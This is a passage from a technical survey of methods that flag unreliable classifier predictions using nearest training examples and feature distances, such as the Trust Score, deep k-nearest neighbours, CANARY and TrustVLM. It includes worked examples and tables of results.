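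The consistency score's advantage over MSP was clearest on adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. These changes can make the wrong class look very likely, and MSP then ranked attacked images as more reliable than normal ones, while the consistency score separated the two groups well. Attackers who knew about the check could evade it, but most of their attacks then failed to change the prediction. Against attackers who did not know about it, measuring how far the feature vector moved worked better than the consistency score at every attack strength.

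## The Trust Score and other checks against nearby training examples

A classifier can give the same softmax probabilities to a typical cat and an unusual dog. Comparing both with labelled training examples can distinguish them if the dog's feature vector is closer to those of known dogs than to those of known cats. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known check of this kind, the Trust Score, which compares the classifier's prediction with that of a nearest-neighbour rule. The score needs only the predicted class, a set of labelled examples and a way to measure distance, so it works with any classifier, including one whose internals are hidden.

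### Computing the Trust Score

The method prepares the training set once, before any new input arrives. Around each training example, it finds the smallest ball that contains k examples of the same class. Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 throughout. A large ball means that few examples of that class lie nearby. The method then drops the fraction α of each class with the largest balls. With α = 0.05 and 5,000 cat pictures, it drops the 250 most isolated cats, and the rest mark out the region where cats are common.

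For a new input, the method measures the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class. It does the same for every other class, keeps the smallest of those distances, and divides:

Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

Suppose the photograph the classifier labelled "cat" lies 4.0 from the nearest cat, 2.0 from the nearest dog and 7.0 from the nearest fox. Its Trust Score is 2.0/4.0 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the predicted class and the nearest other class are equally far away, so flagging scores below 1 catches every prediction that the nearest-neighbour rule would change, including this one. If the classifier had answered "dog", the score would have been 4.0/2.0 = 2.0.

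The Trust Score formula does not use the classifier's confidence, so the photograph would score 0.5 whether its MSP was 0.62 or 0.99. This makes the score a separate check on the prediction, but it also leaves out a signal that already ranks errors well, which is the main reason for combining the score with confidence.

Dropping isolated examples matters because one bad label can reverse a score. Another photograph, which the classifier correctly labels "cat", is 2.0 from the nearest cat and 4.0 from the nearest real dog, so its score is 2.0. If a cat picture mislabelled "dog" lies 1.0 away, the score falls to 0.5. The mislabelled picture sits among cats, far from most pictures labelled "dog", so the ball around it is large and the filter should remove it.

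An open-source version of the method, described in Seldon's *TrustScores*, can use the distance to the k-th nearest example of each class, or the average distance to the k nearest, so that no single example decides the score. A second filter removes examples whose neighbours mostly have other labels. The software also returns the closest class other than the predicted one, so a person checking the flagged photograph would see "dog" as the alternative.

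### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove a link between the Trust Score and the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class for an input. They assume that the examples of each class lie mostly on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. They also assume that stray points make up less than a fraction α of each class, and that the density of examples changes steadily at the edge of the dense region. The most demanding assumption is that whenever an input is clearly closer to one class's dense region than to another's, the closer class is also the more probable one.

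Given enough examples, a score well below 1 then implies, with high probability, that the classifier's answer differs from the best possible classifier's, and a score well above 1 implies that the two agree. If the margin in the distance assumption is 20%, the cutoffs for low and high scores approach 0.8 and 1.25 as the number of examples grows, and the theorem doesn't cover scores between them. The guarantee covers all classifiers at once because the method takes only the prediction from the classifier.

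A prediction can agree with the best possible classifier and still be wrong. If 60% of animals with a certain appearance are cats and 40% are dogs, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 40% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore state that the theorem guarantees the detection of unreasonable decisions, not of errors. Where the dense regions of two classes overlap, the true distance to both is zero, so the ratio is undefined and the theorem gives no result.

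The number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the surface, d, and not on the dimension of the space around it. This helps with images, because their pixels vary together in far fewer ways than the number of pixels suggests. But the guaranteed error in locating a dense region still shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of examples. A thousand times more examples can cut that error by 82% on a two-dimensional surface, but by only 16% on a 20-dimensional one.

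### The original experiments and early objections

Jiang and colleagues ranked test predictions by score, then measured the share of errors among the lowest-scoring predictions and the share of correct predictions among the highest-scoring. They used five small datasets from the UCI archive and three kinds of classifier: neural networks, logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees. The Trust Score consistently did better than the classifier's own confidence. It also did better than a ratio of the distances to the two nearest classes, which doesn't use the classifier's prediction.

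On a small dataset of handwritten digits, the Trust Score's advantage over confidence shrank as the researchers trained a neural network for longer and its accuracy rose.

The Trust Score gave little or no improvement on the image datasets, which are high-dimensional. The researchers tested it with convolutional networks on MNIST (a larger set of handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured distances between logits, between feature vectors of 128 or 512 numbers, and between the same vectors compressed to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

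They are not entirely consistent about which layer to use. They write that distances in later, more processed layers generally work better, but they saw little difference between layers in the image experiments. Those experiments used only feature spaces from the end of the network, so the comparison could not show much about earlier layers.

NIPS published the paper's three peer reviews with it, on a page titled *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018). One reviewer objected to the word "trust", because trust involves a person who relies on a system, and the method ignores that person. The score has no fixed range, so a user cannot tell what 1.7 means, and a score in the 90th percentile does not imply a 90% chance of being right. The reviewer also found it strange that the percentiles seemed to come from the test set. These are good reasons not to show users the raw score, but they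 don't affect how it ranks errors.

Another reviewer asked about two-class problems, where knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. If more than half of the lowest-scoring predictions are wrong, switching them to the other class makes the classifier more accurate. A large gain from the Trust Score may therefore mean that the classifier was poor and that a nearest-neighbour rule would have done better on those inputs. The shrinking advantage on the digits dataset fits this explanation.

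### Later tests and the choice of feature space

The Trust Score did less well in a larger comparison than on the earlier five datasets. Qiu and Miikkulainen compared it with seven other methods on 125 UCI datasets. By average precision for errors, its mean rank was 3.9, compared with 2.9 for MSP, and its rank varied more between datasets than that of any other method. It was the best method on several datasets and the worst on others, both large and small. It did significantly better than their own method, RED, on 16 datasets. The Trust Score can therefore be an excellent choice for a particular tabular dataset, but only a test on labelled data will show whether it is.

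Corbière and colleagues ran the original Trust Score code on image classifiers and on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene.

| Data and network | Error AUROC of MSP | Error AUROC of Trust Score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| House numbers, small convolutional network | 93.2% | 92.2% |
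| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Street scenes, SegNet | 84.4% | 68.3% |

Computational limits partly explain the street-scene result. Every training pixel is a potential neighbour, but the researchers could keep only a small random sample.

Qiu and Miikkulainen got the opposite result on CIFAR-10, also with a VGG-16 network. The area under the precision-recall curve for errors was 48.7% for the Trust Score and 47.0% for MSP, compared with 38.1% and 45.4% in Corbière and colleagues' test. On CIFAR-100, the Trust Score was again slightly ahead in one study and well behind in the other. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest that the feature space explains the difference, because they measured distances between logits, while Corbière and colleagues used a space with more dimensions. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two teams also trained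 their networks differently.

Logits are a convenient space for measuring distance because they have only one dimension per class and are already trained to separate the classes. But distances between logits can use only information already in the classifier's output, which may be why the gains over MSP were so small.

Other work also finds that an image's nearest neighbours depend on the space in which images are compared. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) describes an image by how much each feature contributes to the prediction, instead of by the raw activations. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, this raised the average share of nearest neighbours from the same class from 0.654 to 0.713. In the new space, half or more of the images had neighbours from a single class. A check based on neighbours would have flagged different predictions in the two spaces, even though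 the network was the same.

### Counting the labels of neighbours

A simpler check finds the k nearest training examples of any class and calculates the share that have the predicted label. If the photograph's three nearest neighbours are dogs at distances 2.0 and 2.5 and a cat at 4.0, the share for "cat" is 1/3. With k = 3, the share can take only four values, so many predictions tie. Weighting each neighbour by the inverse of its distance breaks most ties. In this example, the weights are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25, so the weighted share for "cat" is 0.25/1.15 = 0.22.

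*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) applies this weighted share to training data to find labels that look wrong. It compares each image's label with those of its ten nearest neighbours, and low agreement gives a high suspicion score. The same formula gives a reliability score if the label is replaced with the classifier's prediction.

Unlike the Trust Score, the plain share does not require a separate search of each class. It is less informative when no neighbour has the predicted label, because the share is zero whether the nearest example with that label is just outside the group or far away. It also puts rare classes at a disadvantage. If the training set has only four foxes, at most four of ten neighbours can support the answer "fox".

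*Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) compares predictions instead of labels. It proposes measuring uncertainty by neighbour similarity, the share of an input's neighbours that the classifier assigns to the same class as the input. This needs no labels, but it cannot detect a consistent mistake. If a classifier labels all fluffy dogs "cat", a fluffy dog whose neighbours are also fluffy dogs gets a perfect score, even though the neighbours' true labels would reveal the error.

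All these formulas are fixed in advance. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) criticises the Trust Score for this and reports better results with NeighborAgg, which learns how to weigh the neighbours.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Looking for neighbours only in the network's last hidden layer can miss that an image that ends up among cats was among dogs in earlier layers. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, find the 75 training examples in each layer whose representations point in the direction most similar to the image's. For each possible class, they then count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label.

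The table shows how this might turn out for the photograph in a network with three layers.

| Neighbours of the photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Middle layer | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Last layer | 35 | 38 | 2 |
| Neighbours with a different label, all layers | 150 | 102 | 198 |

A count of 102 means little by itself, so the method compares it with counts for labelled examples held back from training. For each held-back example, it counts the neighbours that disagree with the true class. Suppose 30 of 750 such examples have a count of 102 or more, six have 150 or more, and none reaches 198. The support for each class is the corresponding share, which is 0.04 for dog, 0.008 for cat and 0 for fox.

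The method predicts the class with the most support, here "dog", and calls that support, 0.04, the prediction's credibility. It also computes a confidence of one minus the support for the runner-up, or 0.992. "Dog" is clearly better than "cat", but the training data support neither answer well. To check only the original classifier, one can use the support for its prediction, 0.008, as the reliability score.

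As designed, the method replaces the classifier's predictions with its own. In Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, this barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs.

Most of their evidence concerns unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. When they gave the digit network pictures of letters, average credibility was 6%, compared with an average top softmax probability of 33%. When they gave the house-number network CIFAR-10 pictures, the figures were 15% and 52%. On ordinary test images, softmax confidence was closer to the actual accuracy than credibility was. Papernot and McDaniel reply that softmax confidence is above 0.8 for nearly every image, while credibility spreads over the whole range. But widely spread scores don't necessarily rank errors below correct predictions, and the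 paper reports no measure of ranking, such as error AUROC.

They did find a practical use for high credibility. They searched the test sets for images where the method gave high credibility to a class other than the recorded one, and found images with wrong or ambiguous labels among the digits and house numbers. Some apparent confident errors come from such labels, and a good reliability score should not flag them.

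*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also uses nearest-neighbour classifiers at several layers, but to measure how hard an image is for a network. Its measure, prediction depth, depends on how early in the network these classifiers' predictions settle on the final answer. The paper also measures how ambiguous the data are before the network processes them, using the share of disagreeing labels among neighbours in raw pixels.

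### When nearby examples are poor evidence

Every score in this family relies on distance being a good guide to class, which is often not true of raw measurements. If a dataset records age in years and income in dollars, a 30-year-old with an income of $50,000 is about 64 units from a 70-year-old with $50,050, but 100 units from another 30-year-old with $50,100. Income dominates the distance only because its numbers are larger. Seldon warns about such differences in scale, which rescaling each column can fix.

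High dimensionality is harder to fix. If points have 20 independent random coordinates, the distance between two of them typically differs from the average by about 16%. With 512 coordinates it is about 3%, so nearly every ratio of two distances is close to 1 and the ranking depends on tiny differences. Features in a trained network are far from independent, which weakens the effect. Seldon recommends compressing images before computing the score, as Jiang and colleagues did with PCA.

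Adding classes makes a false alarm more likely, because the numerator of the Trust Score is the smallest of the distances to the other classes. The number of other classes that could happen to have an example near the input rises from two with three classes to 99 with 100 classes. Datasets with more classes also tend to have fewer examples of each. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, which is 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10 but only 500 in CIFAR-100.

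A class with few examples seems farther away than it is because its nearest example is likely to be more distant. In two dimensions, a class with a hundredth of the examples seems about ten times as far away. In 20 dimensions the factor is only about 1.26, but if most ratios are close to 1, that is enough to move some across it. Correct predictions of rare classes will therefore be flagged disproportionately often.

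The filters against wrong labels work only when those labels are scattered. If someone has labelled a whole batch of similar cats "dog", each picture's nearest neighbours are close and share its label, so both filters can leave the batch in place. New cats of that kind then get low scores when the classifier correctly predicts "cat" and high scores when it predicts "dog".

When the features come from the classifier itself, training has already moved each image towards others with the same label, and a large network can do this even for images it has only memorised. Classes therefore look much better separated among training images than they will among new inputs. A mislabelled image may also have moved into the middle of the wrong class, where no filter based on distance will find it.

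The same process can hide errors. If a network mistakes an unusual dog for a cat, it may place the dog's feature vector deep among those of cats, and both the softmax and the neighbours will then support the wrong answer. Comparing inputs with held-out labelled examples avoids the memorised neighbourhoods, but the reference set is smaller and the dog's feature vector is still in the wrong place. Features from a different network may not have the same error. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* uses features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, without fine-tuning that network on the new task.

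Neighbours can still help a person review a flagged prediction. In an example from Papernot and McDaniel, a network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images with that label showed basketball players, often with a similar ball in the air. When the researchers cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours showed tennis players, which suggests that the ball had contributed to the mistake.

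Neighbours that mislead a formula can also mislead people. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), volunteers judged a classifier's answers after seeing three nearest neighbours. The neighbours helped them reject some obvious errors, such as a confusion between a horse cart and a grocery store. The volunteers accepted other errors because the recorded label was debatable or the classes looked alike, as with Cardigan and Pembroke corgis.

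### Memory and lookup

MSP needs no stored data, whereas a neighbour check must store its reference examples for as long as the system runs. For CIFAR-10, 50,000 feature vectors of 512 numbers take about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number. For ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, vectors of 768 numbers take about 4 gigabytes. Deep k-nearest neighbours needs more memory because it stores a vector for each layer, and early layers can have tens of thousands of numbers per image.

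Comparing one input with every ImageNet vector takes about a billion multiplications. Seldon's software builds a k-d tree for each class, which divides the space into boxes so that a search can skip most of them. K-d trees work well in a few dimensions but save little computation in hundreds. Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar vectors into the same bucket and searches only the matching buckets. This is much faster but can miss a true nearest neighbour.

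Searching only the predicted class takes less computation. Shin and Kim do this in CANARY, and they also reduce each ImageNet vector to 256 numbers. Their reference set takes about 0.6 gigabytes, and a single check adds about 50 microseconds on a desktop graphics card. The Trust Score must also search other classes to find the nearest one, but one could limit that search to the few classes with the highest softmax probabilities.

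Storing a few representative vectors, or prototypes, for each class saves still more. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) uses prototypes to check CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Averaged over ten datasets of closely related classes, error AUROC was 82.2% for MSP and between 84.4% and 87.0% for three versions of the method. These averages varied by less than 0.1 points across three random choices of prototypes. With SigLIP, another such model, the gain varied widely between datasets. Error AUROC rose from 93.6% to 98.4% on flowers but stayed at about 95.5% on pets.

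## Combining feature distance with softmax confidence

A check against stored examples and a check of the softmax output can disagree, so using both may help, depending on how much they overlap. Distance adds nothing if it is large only when MSP is already low, even if it ranks errors well by itself. If it is large for some of the confident mistakes, it can still help despite ranking errors badly by itself.

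### Distances designed for unfamiliar inputs

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the average of a class, relative to how much the training examples vary in that direction. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) turned it into a confidence score for neural networks. For a feature vector z and a class c with average μ_c, the squared distance is

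M(z, c) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where the covariance matrix Σ records how the features vary together. The score is minus the smallest M over all classes. Suppose cat features have a standard deviation of 2.0 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A picture 2.0 away from the average cat in the wide direction has a squared distance of 1, while a picture 2.0 away in the narrow direction has a squared distance of 16.

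*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example of any class, without using class averages.

Both scores measure how unfamiliar an input is, but classifiers also make many errors on familiar inputs. If a fluffy dog's features lie where the cat and dog classes overlap, they are close to both classes, so the smallest Mahalanobis distance is small. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the Mahalanobis score was not designed for such ambiguity, and suggests comparing the distances to the two closest classes, much as the Trust Score does.

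Features can also overlap because a network never learned to separate them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 only on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the dogs' features lay among those of the cats.

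Improving the detection of unfamiliar inputs can make error detection worse, as with CutMix training. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) found this with the energy score on a ResNet-50. Energy detected unfamiliar images better than MSP, but only because it separated errors from correct predictions less well.

Shin and Kim, who developed CANARY, tested distances as error scores on ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the average error AUROC over 77 shifted test conditions for a vision transformer and two convolutional networks.

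| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

The 0.423 means the transformer's wrong predictions tended to lie closer to a class average than its correct ones. But Mahalanobis distance reached 0.800 for the same network on ObjectNet, a separately collected set of photographs. On altered CIFAR-100 images, the k-th-neighbour distance scored only 0.30 and 0.26 for two networks. Reversing the sign of this distance would make it informative for those two networks but harmful on EfficientNet-B4, so anyone using it should first check its direction on labelled data.

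*CORE* (2026) describes two causes of such instability. Estimates of the covariance matrix are unreliable when there are many features, and in high-dimensional spaces a few training examples become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of inputs.

### How CANARY computes its score

CANARY keeps MSP as the main signal and combines it with the feature vector's distance from the predicted class. It requires no training beyond computing some statistics of the feature vectors, using only training images that the classifier labels correctly.

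CANARY subtracts the average feature vector μ and uses PCA to find and remove the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most, which form the columns of a matrix V:

r = (I − VVᵀ)(z − μ).

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so removing the 512 main directions leaves 256 in which the residual r can vary. The reasoning is that training concentrates the differences between classes in the main directions, where the final layer already uses them.

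The method then measures the distance d from this residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.

MSP and d have different scales, so CANARY converts both into percentiles using correctly classified validation images. The distance percentile, s_r, is the share of those images with a distance greater than d. The confidence percentile, s_m, is the share with an MSP no higher than the photograph's. High values are reassuring in both cases. The reliability score is

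S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r.

Shin and Kim choose the weight w that gives the best error AUROC on ordinary labelled validation images, then keep it fixed for all shifted data. A weight of 1 would rank predictions by MSP alone.

The table works through three photographs that a classifier labels "cat". The typical cat and the unusual dog have the same MSP.

| Photograph | s_m | s_r | S with w = 0.80 | S with w = 0.95 |
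|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat, high confidence | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| Unusual dog, high confidence | 0.60 | 0.01 | −1.33 | −0.72 |
| Typical cat, lower confidence | 0.30 | 0.70 | −1.03 | −1.16 |

Only 1% of correctly classified validation images lie as far out as the dog, so with a weight of 0.80 the dog ranks lowest. With a weight of 0.95, the less confident cat ranks lowest, but the dog still ranks below the typical cat of equal confidence.

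The logarithm gives heavy weight to extreme distances and little weight to differences among ordinary ones. If an image lies farther out than every validation image, s_r is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the code needs a small positive minimum for s_r.

### Most class distance repeats the confidence

Shin and Kim chose this design through a factorial experiment that varied which directions to remove, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with its predicted class or with the whole training set. When distance was the only score for ViT-B/16, the choice of comparison group had the largest effect. Using the predicted class raised error AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for the choice of directions and 1.5 for the distance measure.

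After fusion with MSP, the advantage of using the predicted class shrank to about 0.2 points on every network. An image far from its predicted class usually has a low MSP too, so the distance mostly lowers the scores of predictions that already rank low. Shin and Kim call this conditional redundancy, and it is a good reason to judge a candidate distance by how much it adds to MSP rather than by its own AUROC.

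The remaining 0.2 points are an average, and comparing within the class matters more on some data. On ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that ResNet-50 networks often misclassify, the fused score beat MSP for every network when the comparison was within the class. When the comparison was against the whole training set, the gains were smaller, and ViT-B/16 did worse than with MSP alone.

The nearest-neighbour distance has the advantage of assuming no particular shape for a class. On ViT-B/16, where residuals are roughly bell-shaped, a Gaussian fitted separately to each class ranked errors as well as the neighbour distance did (0.748 and 0.747, respectively). On Swin-B, a transformer whose residuals contain more extreme values, the Gaussian scored 0.740 and the neighbour distance 0.760.

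The case for removing the main directions is weaker. Shin and Kim say that a detector avoids redundancy only if they are removed, but in their own tests, varying the share of directions removed from 0 to 90% changed the fused AUROC by at most 0.0021. They argue that the main directions repeat what MSP already contributes, so including them makes no difference after fusion. That fits the factorial results, but it also means the full feature vector would work about as well. The main practical benefit of removing them is a smaller reference set.

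### Gains on shifted images

The main test used five ImageNet networks, each under 77 shifted conditions. Seventy-five were artificial corruptions (15 types, such as noise and blur, at five strengths), and the other two were ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and condition by excess AURC and in 379 by error AUROC, and its largest loss of error AUROC was 0.02 points. It was the best of 20 scores in 308 combinations.

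These counts show that CANARY is safe to add, but they give little information about how much it helps. The 385 combinations are also less independent than their number suggests, because 375 of them come from corrupting the same validation images. The table gives the gains over MSP in percentage points of error AUROC.

| Network | Error AUROC of MSP on ordinary images | Weight w | Average gain, 77 conditions | Gain on ImageNet-R | Gain on ObjectNet |
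|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 2.80 | 1.74 |

The gains are larger where MSP is worse at ranking errors, so a developer can estimate the benefit in advance from MSP's error AUROC on ordinary validation data. They are also larger on natural shifts than on most corruptions. For ViT-B/16, combining the two scores is hardly worth the extra code.

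Differences in network design could have produced this pattern, so Shin and Kim also compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning. One version was slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), but its MSP ranked errors less well (0.865 against 0.878). CANARY's average gain was 0.42 points for this version and 0.08 for the other. This is good evidence that the quality of MSP drives the gain, although the relationship was observed in nine networks and has no theoretical derivation.

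The features may contain more useful information even where CANARY gains little. fDBD, a score based on the distance to the boundaries between classes, beat CANARY on ImageNet-R for all five networks. For ViT-B/16, fDBD improved on MSP by 2.9 points and CANARY by only 0.17. But by excess AURC, fDBD matched or beat MSP in only 53 of the 385 combinations, so using it alone would be risky because the result would depend on the kind of shift.

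CANARY still detected errors poorly on the hardest photographs, those in ImageNet-A, where its AUROC ranged from 0.556 for ResNet-50 to 0.712 for ConvNeXt-B. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method, like other neighbour checks, cannot detect a confident error whose features are typical of the wrong class.

On CIFAR-100, the residual alone was a weak error detector, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.57, compared with about 0.75 for vision transformers. The tuned weights for the two networks were 0.90 and 0.95, and the average gains were 0.45 and 0.11 points.

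### Ways of combining scores that add noise

A badly chosen formula can make the combination much worse than MSP. Shin and Kim tested a formula from work on unfamiliar inputs, which multiplies MSP by one minus the percentile of a feature-based error. It lowered error AUROC by 5.6 to 10.6 points on four networks. The percentiles of ordinary images spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the formula cuts the MSP of half of them by at least 50%. A correct prediction with an MSP of 0.99 and a percentile of 0.5 scores 0.495, which ranks it below a wrong prediction with an MSP of 0.60 and a percentile of 0.1, which scores 0.54.

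Applying CANARY's formula to the same feature-based errors reduced the loss in performance but did not eliminate it. Six of eight combinations still ranked errors worse than MSP, by up to 2.7 points, and the other two gained at most 0.35. These feature-based errors do not depend on the predicted class and largely repeat MSP, so they add little even when combined with a careful formula.

Xia and Bouganis designed an earlier rule, SIRC, to leave the ranking of ordinary inputs nearly untouched. With MSP as the first score and a feature-based score s as the second, it is

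C = −(1 − MSP)(1 + exp(−b(s − a))).

The value of a is three standard deviations below the average of s on ordinary data, and b is one divided by that standard deviation. For an image with an average s, the last factor is 1.05, so its ranking depends on MSP. For an image whose s is six standard deviations below average, the factor is about 21, so with an MSP of 0.99 it gets the same score as an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.80.

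Xia and Bouganis intended s to catch unfamiliar inputs and did not expect it to identify misclassifications. In Shin and Kim's comparison, SIRC with the length of the residual as s matched or improved on MSP in 289 of the 385 combinations when measured by excess AURC, but in only 215 when measured by error AUROC. It nearly tied with CANARY on ResNet-50 but trailed it by up to 3.9 points elsewhere.

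Simple distance measures can also hurt error detection on ordinary test images. For Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network, adding the distance from the class average lowered error AUROC from 0.9235 to 0.8814. Tuning the weight on labelled examples gives some protection, because it can show that the distance should have little or no influence. If the best weight is close to 1 and the gain is negligible, MSP alone is the sensible choice.

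### Comparing images with images in vision-language models

Distance has more to add when the classifier predicts in a different way, as CLIP does. CLIP turns an image and a set of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" into vectors, then picks the phrase whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. The image and phrase vectors occupy separate regions of the space, and some classes are easier to tell apart by comparing images with each other. In an example from *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, the gap in similarity between "dog" and "seaplane" was 0.13 when comparing images with text and 0.29 when comparing images with each other.

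The paper's method, TrustVLM, makes a prototype for each class by averaging the vectors of 16 labelled images. A separate vision network can supply these vectors. To get a reliability score, TrustVLM adds CLIP's MSP to the cosine similarity between the input and the prototype of the predicted class. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If CLIP labels an image of a dog "seaplane" with an MSP of 0.80 and the similarity to the seaplane prototype is 0.10, the score is 0.90. A correct label of "dog" with an MSP of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.70 gets 1.30.

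Over ten datasets, adding the similarity raised average error AUROC from 82.2% for MSP to 87.0%, although the similarity alone reached only 77.2%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the share of errors accepted fell from 70% to 54%. These figures use prototypes from DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. With CLIP's own image vectors, the average was 84.7%, so about half of the gain came from DINOv2's better or more independent image features. The gain also varied by dataset, from 9.1 points on satellite images to 0.1 on cars and pets.

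This comparison favours TrustVLM, because it uses labelled images and MSP uses none. Someone with 16 labelled images per class could also use them to improve the predictions, and for most uses avoiding errors is better than flagging them. Improving the predictions this way raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 76.3%, and accuracy on satellite images from 42.1% to 83.6%. Error AUROC fell from 87.0% to 84.3%, but AURC, multiplied by 1,000, improved from 168 to 112.

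Prototypes help less when they come from a different kind of image than the test images. With prototypes made from sketches, error AUROC on other sketches rose from 80.7% to 84.4%. With prototypes made from ordinary ImageNet photographs, it rose from 80.8% to 82.4%, and on ImageNet-A it fell from 76.1% to 75.9%.

A developer with more labelled data could train an error detector instead. *ViLU* (2025) takes this approach with CLIP and reports better detection than softmax confidence in tests on 13 image datasets.

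### Neighbours in text classification

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, use neighbours to adjust the softmax itself. Their method, kNN-UE, finds the K training examples nearest to a text in feature space and multiplies all its logits by

W = (α/K) × (e^(−d₁/τ) + … + e^(−d_K/τ)) + λ(m/K + b),

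where d₁ to d_K are the distances to the neighbours and m is the number of neighbours with the predicted label. The constants α, τ, λ and b come from fitting the confidences to labelled validation data. A small W flattens the probabilities but never changes the prediction. Temperature scaling applies one constant to every input, whereas W differs between inputs and can therefore reorder them, even with two classes.

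The cat photograph, with logits 2.05, 1.32 and 0, can illustrate the effect as well as a text could. Suppose α and λ are 0.5, τ is 1, b is 0.1, and the three nearest neighbours are at distances 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. If all three are cats, W is 0.75 and the top probability is 0.56. If only one is a cat, W falls to 0.42 and the top probability to 0.46.

Hashimoto and colleagues used 32 neighbours and tested the method with DeBERTa language models on three tasks: telling positive reviews from negative ones, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and finding names of people, places and organisations. The table gives excess AURC (lower is better), averaged over five training runs, with and without the part of W that counts labels.

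| Test text | Softmax confidence | Distances only | Distances and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Restaurant reviews (shifted) | 11.8 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 31.3 | 30.2 | 23.8 |
| Sentence pairs from another source (shifted) | 37.6 | 37.3 | 35.0 |
| Names in broadcast news | 21.9 | 17.6 | 20.1 |
| Names in newswire (shifted) | 81.5 | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Names in telephone calls (shifted) | 76.1 | 65.4 | 71.8 |

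Using neighbours improved the results in every row, but the gains on shifted reviews and sentence pairs are within the variation between runs. AUROC on the reviews and sentence pairs changed by less than 0.3 points. Calibration improved much more, and the expected calibration error on film reviews fell from 4.4% to 1.0%.

Counting labels helped with reviews and sentence pairs. On restaurant reviews, it lowered the average confidence of wrong predictions from 0.82 to 0.72, while the average for correct predictions fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. For names, counting labels made the ranking worse, which Hashimoto and colleagues link to uneven class sizes or the large number of classes. A developer should therefore test the two parts of W separately.

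The nearest-neighbour search adds little time when each text needs only one search, but finding names requires one for every word, which doubled the processing time on broadcast news from 2.5 to 5.0 seconds. Faster approximate searches reduced it to 2.9 seconds. They found only 0.02% of the true nearest neighbours, but excess AURC stayed at 20.1, so examples from roughly the right region seem to be enough for ranking errors.

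## Learning to aggregate neighbours on a graph of examples

The Trust Score has no weights to learn, and kNN-UE has only four constants to fit. NeighborAgg, the method from *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, is a small model that learns from labelled examples how much each neighbour should count and how much to rely on the classifier's own probabilities. It is closely related to graph neural networks, which pass information between connected examples.

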